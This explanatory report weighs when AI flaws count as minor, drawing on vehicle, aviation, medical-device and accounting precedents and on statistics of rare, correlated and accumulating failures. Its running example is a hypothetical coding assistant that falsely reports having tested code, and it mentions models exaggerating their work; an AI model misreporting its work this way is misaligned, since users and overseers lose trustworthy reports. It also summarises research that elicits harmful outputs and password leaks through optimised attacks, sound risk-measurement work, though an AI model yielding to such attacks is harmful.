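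The case took four years, from GM's first petition in November 2016 to the denial in November 2020. According to the Federal Register notice, GM then had 30 days to propose a schedule for notifying owners and starting repairs. The propellant kept ageing in the years before the denial, so even a strict test can leave people at risk for years if the regulator waits for the company to finish its research.

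### Tesla's rolling stops

Vehicle law already covers some AI systems. In October 2020, Tesla released driving software that could roll through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), filed with NHTSA, lists seven conditions for this behaviour. The software could do this only if the driver had enabled the behaviour, the car was approaching an all-way stop at under 5.6 mph, the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

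Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature and then agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles. It knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the feature, which had been in use for 15 months. Tesla carried out the recall by sending an update over the internet that switched the feature off.

The software was working as Tesla had designed it, so its behavior might not have counted as a flaw under Cattell and colleagues' definition, which depends on what the makers have documented. The recall still treated it as a defect because entering the junction without stopping could increase the risk of a collision. An outside standard, such as a traffic law, can prevent a developer from ruling out a flaw by documenting the behavior as intended.

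Tesla estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Physical defects often vary from one item to the next, as they did among Harbor Freight's lights, but every car with the same software had the same rule for stop signs. This made the problem easy to find and fix, but any mistake in the seven conditions would have been present in every car.

A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles because their driving software could behave unsafely at junctions, including by failing to stop completely (Fortune, 2023).

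### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the US, drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo taxi going around a bus in this situation. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing a software fix on every affected car by 17 November, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

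The violations continued after Waymo updated its software. In a letter dated 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five that month after the update, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Some of these may have happened before the fix reached every car. The district's lawyer said one car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, including at least four since the November update.

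Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were picking up and dropping off students. Atlanta's schools, which had recorded nine violations since May 2025, made a similar request (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo refused Austin's request. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that Waymo was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He added that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year.

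Peña's comparison is relevant to the district's request because, if Waymo had stopped, some of its passengers would have travelled in cars driven by people. But the totals don't show which group is more careful, because Austin has so many more human drivers than robotaxis that they would commit far more violations even if each one was much more careful. Comparing the two requires the number of stopped buses that each group encountered. Waymo said its cars handled thousands of encounters with school buses a week across the country, but its statement gave no violation rate for its cars or for human drivers.

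An incident on 12 January gives some support to both sides. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a Waymo car had stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software's first response was cautious, and the failure came from the car and the remote worker together, so a company that tested only the driving software might have missed it.

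Waymo also used a human baseline after one of its cars hit a girl who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January. She had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, based on its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This compares the car's braking with a human's in the same situation, but a careful driver might have already been going more slowly near a school. NHTSA's investigation covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones.

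On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the school-bus fix had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the date of the fix. NHTSA has not published the total. The fix did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it, because NHTSA's count may cover more months after the fix than before it, and Waymo may have been driving more miles. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny, although a citation requires somebody to record the violation and report it. By mid-November, NHTSA had not decided whether the fix was adequate.

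Under NHTSA's approach to inconsequential defects, the lack of collisions would barely help Waymo's case, since the danger to a child who steps out from behind a bus is obvious. But Waymo never sought an exemption, and a recall does not necessarily take a vehicle off the road. The robotaxis kept running while the company tried to fix them, and the districts that wanted a pause during school hours could only ask for one. A regulator can judge a flaw serious enough to require a fix and still allow the system to operate for a year with that flaw.

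### Aviation: adding up the risk across a fleet

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses the risk of a known aircraft fault by estimating both the danger to a person on a single flight and the number of accidents the fault will cause across the fleet if nobody corrects it. A fault that looks negligible for a single flight can still have an alarming estimate for the fleet.

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. In November, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should respond. In an analysis the following month, the FAA estimated that the fault would cause about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it.

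The estimate of 15 crashes covered decades of flights by thousands of planes, most of them not yet built, so the implied risk during the few months needed for a fix was small. The FAA did not consider 15 crashes acceptable, but it let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the plane three days later.

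A second crash so soon would have been very unlikely if the estimate had been right, though it doesn't prove that the estimate was too low. The decision also relied heavily on a temporary remedy, emergency instructions for pilots, and instructions are the weakest kind of protection. The Ethiopian crew followed some of them and still could not regain control.

AI developers can borrow the FAA's method of adding up expected harm across a fleet, but they should be more cautious about its reasoning on temporary risk. A company that keeps a flawed model in service until the next version arrives needs to estimate the harm in those months and allow for the estimate being badly wrong. It should also decide beforehand what evidence would make it withdraw the model. It should not wait for a second serious incident when the first has already shown what the flaw can do.

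### Medical devices: ranking recalls by danger

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts recalls of medical devices into three classes. Class I covers products that have a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm to health. Class II covers products that may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or that have a remote probability of causing serious harm. Class III covers products that are unlikely to cause any harm.

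In a Class III recall, a company may have to correct a device that breaks the rules even though the fault will probably hurt nobody. The recall class mainly affects how urgently the company acts and how thoroughly it checks that customers have responded. Companies can handle some minor violations without a recall. As with cars, a recalled device may stay in use while the maker corrects it.

The FDA chooses a class by considering how serious the harm would be, how likely it is, and whether it has already happened. It also considers which groups face the greatest risk, such as children or surgical patients, so a company can't dismiss a danger to a small group because the average risk is low. The vendor of the coding assistant could likewise estimate the harm separately for hospitals, banks and hobbyists.

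A small software fault can belong in Class I if a patient depends on the device. In 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of a phone app for its insulin pumps. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the constant communication drained the pump's battery. A pump with a flat battery stops delivering insulin. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths. An app crash is usually a nuisance, and testing the app alone might have led the company to classify the fault as minor.

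*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause of recalls.

Only about 6% of the devices had a recall, but this doesn't measure how many were faulty, because a device that misreads scans will escape a recall if doctors never notice its mistakes or correct them without reporting them. The 60 recalled devices averaged about three recalls each, which suggests that problems often continued after the first recall, although a later recall may have concerned a different fault. The early timing of the recalls suggests that testing before release missed problems that appeared soon afterwards.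 The FDA clears most AI devices through a process that compares them with a product already on the market and usually requires no clinical trial.

### Accounting: small errors that add up

Company accounts contain errors too, and a company does not have to correct every one. Under US securities law, an error is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Accountants had often used a rule of thumb that an error below 5% of a figure such as net income was immaterial. Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, issued in 1999 by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, rejected relying on that rule alone.

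The bulletin allows a company to start by measuring an error as a percentage, but it must then consider the error's effects. A small error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in the earnings trend, conceals an illegal transaction, or helps managers earn a bonus. The company must assess each error separately and then all of them together. It can't make small errors on purpose to manage its reported earnings and then defend them as immaterial.

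A federal appeals court took this approach in *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities* (2000). Investors alleged that the company had reported income in the wrong year to preserve a long record of rising earnings. The trial judge dismissed the case partly because the disputed amount was only about 1.7% of revenue. The appeals court reinstated the case, citing the SEC bulletin, and held that the judge should not have ruled the amount immaterial on the percentage alone.

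The Supreme Court rejected a different numerical shortcut in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold a cold remedy, and some users had reported losing their sense of smell. The company argued that it did not have to tell investors about the reports because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously disagreed, but said a company does not have to disclose every report of harm. Whether it must disclose depends on the source, content and context of the reports.

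Errors can also build up from year to year. Suppose a company overstates a debt by an extra $20 million each year for five years. The error in the fifth year's profit is $20 million, but the balance sheet carries forward the earlier errors and overstates the debt by $100 million. Before 2006, companies could judge the error by either amount, and a company that looked only at the yearly effect could leave a large total uncorrected.

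The SEC's Staff Accounting Bulletin 108 closed this gap by requiring a company to calculate the error both ways and correct its accounts if either result is material. If fixing the whole $100 million at once would distort this year's profit, the company must correct the earlier years' figures instead.

The same two calculations would help the coding assistant's vendor. It could count this month's false reports and estimate how much untested code from earlier months remains in its customers' software. The total amount of untested code could keep growing even if the monthly number of false reports stays constant or falls. A patch that prevents new false reports would leave the old code untested, so the vendor might also need to tell customers which past reports were false.

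A developer whose AI system has several minor flaws would also have to add up their effects. Accountants can do this easily because they measure every error in money. AI developers have no such common unit, so they would need to set separate limits for some kinds of harm.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose AI could adopt several of these practices now, without a new law. They could judge a flaw by what happens to a person who encounters it, and give little weight to a lack of complaints when users are unlikely to notice the problem. They could estimate the total harm across all users as well as the risk per use, assess the most vulnerable users separately, and count errors that remain from earlier periods. A developer may be reluctant to do this work if it might then have to restrict a profitable product.

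Other parts of the older systems depend on products having fixed uses. An airbag has one job, and a car should stop for a school bus with its lights flashing. People use a general-purpose model to write poems, medical advice and payment software, so NHTSA's question about the person who encounters the defect has no single answer. The developer would have to ask it for each important use, and may not know them all.

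Flaws in AI systems are also harder to fix. Tesla could switch off the rolling stop because it was a separate feature. Developers usually cannot switch off a language model's tendency to exaggerate its work, and training the model to do this less may change other behaviour. They may have to rely on restrictions and outside checks while they look for a better fix.

Regulators also know roughly where older products are. Tesla could identify each of the 53,822 cars in its recall from its software records. The developer of a hosted model can count accounts and requests, but it may not know who uses the products other companies built on the model. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone may be running a copy that the developer can't update or recall.

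The biggest difference with AI is who decides whether a flaw is minor. GM collected thousands of test results and had to defend them before NHTSA, which hired its own expert and could order a recall. The public could read much of the evidence and comment on it. Most AI developers judge their own everyday flaws in private, and adopting NHTSA's test word for word would not change who decides. The EU AI Act's duties to correct or recall a system mainly concern high-risk uses.

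## How the number of uses changes the size of a rare flaw

The FAA estimated that a fault in the 737 MAX, though unlikely to crash any one flight, would cause about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. AI developers can make the same calculation, often with far more uses. People query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*), so a behaviour that testers never see may occur regularly once the system is in service.

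### The expected-harm formula

The R-BED formula gives the expected loss from a single use of a system. The total over a given period also depends on exposure:

expected harm = exposure × prevalence × share of instances not caught × severity.

Severity here means the average harm per instance that nobody catches in time. Many uncaught false reports do no damage because the code happens to work, and these count as zero in the average.

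Suppose customers of the hypothetical coding assistant run 4 million sessions a day. At a rate of one false report per 2,000 sessions, the assistant produces 2,000 false reports a day. If reviewers catch 95% of them, 100 remain each day, or 36,500 a year. If each uncaught report wastes 10 hours of a customer's work on average, the flaw wastes 1,000 hours a day.

The estimate of harm is only as reliable as its least certain input, which is usually the share not caught or the severity. If reviewers catch 90% of the false reports instead of 95%, the number they miss doubles. If the figures for prevalence, the share not caught and severity could each be three times too low, the true harm could be 27 times the estimate.

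Averages can also mislead when the factors are related. Reviewers tend to catch obvious errors, so the ones they miss may be worse than usual. A single calculation for all software would understate the harm if false reports were both more common and more harmful in payment software. The formula also leaves out harm from errors that feed into later steps, unless the severity figure includes it.

The number of harmful outputs also varies around its daily average. Angell and colleagues describe a model that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output each time. It would produce one harmful output a day on average, but none on about 37% of days. A day or two without a harmful output is therefore weak evidence that the flaw has gone.

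### What a test can miss

If the assistant makes a false report in 1 of 2,000 sessions, the chance that a test of 500 sessions shows none is

(1 − 1/2,000)^500 ≈ 0.78.

A company that ran this test would have about a 78% chance of finding nothing wrong. It would need about 6,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one false report. A single false report would confirm that the flaw exists but give only a very rough estimate of how often it occurs, because one in 6,000 sessions is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 240,000 to 1 in 1,100.

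Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial shows no sign of a feared side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact calculation. If the true rate is p, the chance of no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

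A company that finds no failures in 10,000 trials can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 10 million uses a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or zero, so the company can't use this upper limit as an estimate of actual harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, warns that this calculation, known as the rule of three, can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

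The guide also applies the rule to subgroups, where it gives a much weaker bound. If only 200 of the 10,000 trials involved payment software, the upper bound for that software is 3 in 200, or 1.5%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a finding of no events. The upper bound on the failure rate is higher when the detector misses some failures. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra found roughly 60% of false reports. If a detector with that rate found none in 10,000 sessions, the upper bound would rise from 3 to about 5 in 10,000, or up to about 5,000 failures a day at 10 million daily uses.

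Testing alone cannot show that a flaw will be rare enough in a heavily used system. To show with 95% confidence that a system used 10 million times a day fails less than once a day on average, a company would need about 30 million trials without a failure, equal to three days of real traffic.

### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that a test was too small to show. Their method relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Two prompts may both get a safe answer on the first try, even if one has a 1-in-20 chance of a harmful answer and the other 1 in 10 million. The researchers call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and it shows how close a model came to failing a test it passed.

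Angell and colleagues found that testing a model only once per request can miss most of the requests it sometimes responds to harmfully. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as a request for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

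The method of Jones and colleagues uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It works as follows:

- The researchers measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
- They take the ten highest scores and estimate S(ψ), the share of all prompts that would score above each one.
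- They fit a straight line, log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b. Under fairly general conditions, the most extreme scores should lie close to such a line.
- They extend the line to the point where S = 1/n, which gives the score that about one prompt in n will exceed.

With 1,000 test prompts, for instance, researchers can measure how scores rise between the top 1% and the top 0.1%, then predict how high the riskiest prompt among 100,000 would score.

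They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. In most of the tests they measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. When the method extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

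The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a company deciding whether to leave a flaw alone. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated across three orders of magnitude at most, and their test prompts came from the same source as the prompts they made forecasts about. The coding assistant's vendor would exceed that range if it tested 1,000 sessions and then served 4 million on the first day. Its customers would also bring new kinds of work.

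Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecasts can be badly wrong on real prompts. Using messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to only 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

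Their analysis splits the forecast error into parts. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the scores follow a curve instead of a straight line, the error can go either way. The forecast is too low when real use includes a dangerous kind of prompt that the test happened to miss. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Better statistics can't fix this if scores on the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

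Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it so that its worst failures follow the forecast more closely. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. But when they removed a safeguard from the training and always used the same split of prompts, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. A developer would therefore need to check that a more predictable model is also safer. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so the method may work differently on the most capable systems.

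### Measuring rare failures more cheaply

To measure rare failures with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

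The same technique showed how sensitive the results are to wording. The estimated chance that a model called Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million. Among 25 rewordings of the question, the highest estimated chance was 19%. A company that precisely measures the risk for one phrasing could still misjudge how often the flaw occurs by several orders of magnitude.

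*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) addresses a case closer to a known flaw, where safety training has made a behaviour rare without removing it. Its method partly reverses the effect of that training to make failures more frequent, measures their rate, and extrapolates back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 labelled runs and a low-compute unlabelled scan, the method could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of the sampling to partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

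These methods could make it harder for a developer to claim that a flaw is too rare to measure. But Angell and colleagues' technique requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. It also relies on an automated judge to recognise harmful answers. The experiments covered single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering, whereas a coding session can involve hundreds of steps.

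Replaying real conversations avoids some of the doubts about artificial test prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this with a new model before release, then checks the predicted rates against actual use. According to AlgeriaTech, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but the method can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, a flaw below that limit could still occur almost 50 times daily. Tool use, which the coding assistant depends on, is the hardest case because the replay may have to reconstruct files and other outside conditions that have since changed.

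### When failures happen together

A shared trigger makes simultaneous failures more likely without changing the expected number of failures. Suppose two banks each have a 1-in-2,000 chance on any day of releasing untested code because of a false report. If their failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in 4 million days. If a single trigger, such as a bad update to the assistant, causes every failure, both will fail together about once in 2,000 days, which is 2,000 times as often. In both cases, the expected number of failures is 1 per 1,000 days.

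Even a tiny correlation matters when a system has millions of uses. For N sessions with prevalence p, and a correlation ρ between failures in any two sessions, the variance of the daily count is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 4 million sessions a day, a rate of 1 in 2,000 and no correlation between sessions, the standard deviation is about 45, so nearly every day would bring between 1,900 and 2,100 false reports. If the correlation were only 0.001, the average would still be 2,000, but the standard deviation would be about 2,800, and some days would bring several times the average.

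The same number of errors can do more harm when they come on a few bad days, because people have limited time to catch them. Suppose reviewers can check up to 2,000 of an assistant's false reports a day and catch 95% of those they check. If the assistant makes 2,000 every day for ten days, 1,000 reach customers. If it makes all 20,000 on one day, 18,100 reach customers, about 18 times as many.

Economists and computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with a crop that a single disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) starts from the worry that they could all fail at once, and shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

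In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the next name on the same ranking, so it is exposed to the same mistakes. If it uses its own evaluator, it gets a separate ranking. Under certain conditions, each firm does better by choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, but the two would hire better people on average if both used human evaluators. This happens only when the algorithm's advantage is small enough, because a nearly perfect algorithm would give both firms excellent candidates.

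The result is about competition for a limited pool, so it does not apply directly to coding assistants, whose customers don't compete for the same sessions. But it shows that testing one customer at a time can miss an effect that appears only when many customers use the same system. The size of that effect is still an open question. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

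Using models from different companies may not prevent correlated failure. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but be more likely to make the same ones.

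These figures don't show how often two models fail at the same time, because they cover only questions that both got wrong. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) offers a measure that divides the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For two systems that each fail 10% of people, the expected rate is 1%. If both systems actually fail the same 5% of people, the ratio is 5.

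Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having a second model check the first. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. The coding assistant's vendor could not assume that a second model catches 95% of false reports just because it catches 95% of errors planted by engineers. Comparing each report with the record of commands would be a more independent check.

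### Whether benefits grow as fast as harms

A developer might object that the raw numbers are misleading, since a system with more users also does more good. If the average use brings benefit b and harm h, then N uses bring a net benefit of N(b − h). When b exceeds h, increasing N makes the net benefit larger and can't make it negative.

In the coding example, suppose the assistant saves customers half an hour per session. It would save 2 million hours and waste 1,000 at 4 million sessions a day, or save 2,000 hours and waste one at 4,000 sessions a day. The ratio of hours saved to hours wasted is 2,000 to 1 in both cases. A vendor that cites only the 36,500 uncaught reports a year makes the assistant look worse than it is.

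This is a good argument against withdrawing the assistant, but it doesn't justify leaving the flaw in place. The effort needed to develop a fix depends little on the number of customers, while the harm the fix prevents grows with every session. If a patch takes 5,000 hours of engineering, the harm it prevents would offset that effort in five days at 4 million sessions a day, but would take nearly 14 years to do so at 4,000 sessions a day. A large developer therefore has reason to fix flaws that a small one could reasonably ignore, even if both products have the same ratio of benefit to harm.

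The argument also relies on the assumptions that harms can be added together, that gains can make up for losses, and that the people who benefit are the ones who bear the risk. These assumptions are reasonable for a minor nuisance spread evenly among willing customers. In other cases, the ratio alone is not enough to justify keeping the system in service.

Harm may fall repeatedly on the same people. If 36,500 customers each lose 10 hours in a year, most will hardly notice, but if the same total loss falls on 100 customers, each loses 3,650 hours. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes this danger in hiring, where over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same résumé-screening service. Even if the software is accurate for most people, an applicant it misjudges could be rejected by one employer after another.

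Kim and colleagues simulated such a market, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, almost everyone would get at least one interview, but when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none. That share was highest when all the firms used the same model. Yet in a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, a single shared model gave the applicants who found jobs the best matches on average, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers.

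Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% is not a count of mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of shutting people out of every opportunity. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on monoculture in hiring, which identified a different danger of a shared algorithm.

The ratio also changes when harm rises sharply past a threshold. A bank may cope with ten faulty payment updates in a year but not with ten in one afternoon. As more of the bank's teams use the assistant, the benefits may rise steadily while the chance of ten faulty updates in one afternoon rises much faster.

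Suppose instead that the harm is irreversible, and the assistant has a one-in-a-billion chance per session of permanently destroying a customer's only copy of its records. At 4,000 sessions a day, the chance of at least one such loss within a year is about 0.15%. At 4 million sessions a day, it is about 77%. The expected loss per session is the same, but the small vendor will probably never face the problem, while the large one should plan on it. The hours other customers save will not restore the records, and a patch after the first loss comes too late for the customer who suffered it. If the flaw caused a death, few people would accept saved working time as compensation.

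The people harmed may also get nothing from the product. A bank benefits from faster programming, but its account holders suffer if untested code blocks their wages or rent payments. Similarly, Waymo's cars serve their passengers but can endanger children crossing in front of a school bus. Adding satisfied customers increases the total benefit the vendor counts but doesn't help these people, who never agreed to the risk and may not know the system exists. The vendor would need to set a separate limit on harm to them and compensate them for any losses it can repay.

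## Experiments and models of small errors that accumulate

The expected-harm formula treats each use of a system as separate, so doubling the number of uses doubles the harm. Harm can grow faster than that when one error leads to another. An agent may build on its own earlier mistake, a person may keep returning to a chatbot that misleads them slightly each time, and a developer may train a new model on the flawed output of an old one.

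### Errors in long tasks

If a flaw occurs in a share p of steps, independently each time, the chance that a task of n steps contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The coding assistant makes a false report in 1 of every 2,000 sessions, so a project of 100 sessions has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one, and a project of 1,000 sessions has about a 39% chance. The risk is therefore serious for a team that uses the assistant for a year, even if it seems negligible to someone who uses it once.

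*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how long a task a model can finish. If each step has probability p of an error and a single error ruins the task, the longest task that a model completes with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(1 − p) steps. The coding assistant would have a 50% chance of getting through about 1,386 sessions without a false report. Halving the rate of false reports would double that length, so a patch that seems pointless for single sessions could be valuable to customers with long projects.

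The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that nobody corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

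The models also became less accurate as they went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not just old mistakes carrying forward. To find the cause, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors this history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models maintained their accuracy better over a long, error-free history, but errors in the history still reduced it.

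"Thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a correct one. Thinking models could also do much more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

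Adding numbers from a list is far simpler than maintaining software, and developers have released stronger models since. But the experiment shows why the coding assistant's vendor should measure the rate of false reports late in long projects as well as in fresh sessions. If the assistant reads its own earlier reports, one false report could make another more likely, and the figure of 1 in 2,000 would understate the rate in the projects that matter most.

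### Errors that later steps correct or build on

Suppose the assistant falsely reports that it tested a function for calculating refunds. The error disappears if the assistant rewrites the function a week later and runs the tests this time. But if it writes fifty other functions that rely on the first one, a mistake in the refund calculation may spread through all of them, and fixing it then takes much more work.

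A simple model shows how much this matters. Let x be the average number of undiscovered errors in a project. Each session adds p new errors, later work finds and removes a share c of the existing ones, and each existing error causes g further errors on average. After one more session the number is

(1 + g − c)x + p.

If one session in 2,000 introduces an error, and errors are never corrected and don't spread, a project would contain an average of 0.5 errors after 1,000 sessions and 5 after 10,000. If people find and correct 2% of the existing errors in each session and none spread, the average levels off at 0.025. If each error also causes 0.01 new ones per session, the average levels off at 0.05. But if each causes 0.03 new ones, errors spread faster than people find them, and the average reaches about 7 after 500 sessions and keeps rising.

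The rate of false reports is the same in every case. A vendor that knows only this rate can't tell whether errors will level off or multiply. It would also need to know how quickly customers find old errors and how much work they build on them in the meantime.

### Documents edited again and again

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much damage models do to documents when nobody corrects their mistakes. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and asked 19 models to make a series of edits. Each edit was paired with another that reversed it. For example, a model might split an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merge the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so they could measure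 the damage by comparing the returned document with the original.

After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, the 19 models had deleted or corrupted an average of half the documents' content. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, damaged about 25%. When four models ran for 100 edits, the damage was still growing at the end, though more slowly, and GPT-5.4's score fell below 60%.

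Unlike in the adding task, a model could not see its earlier mistakes, because each edit was a new session. The errors accumulated because each edit started from the document damaged by earlier edits.

About 80% of the damage came from drops of at least 10 percentage points, rather than from many small mistakes. Models usually completed a round trip almost perfectly but occasionally lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single trip. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 3.2% on average in the first round trip, which a developer might call minor, but 6.5% of its runs had already had a drop of at least 10 points, and that share rose to 38% by the tenth round trip.

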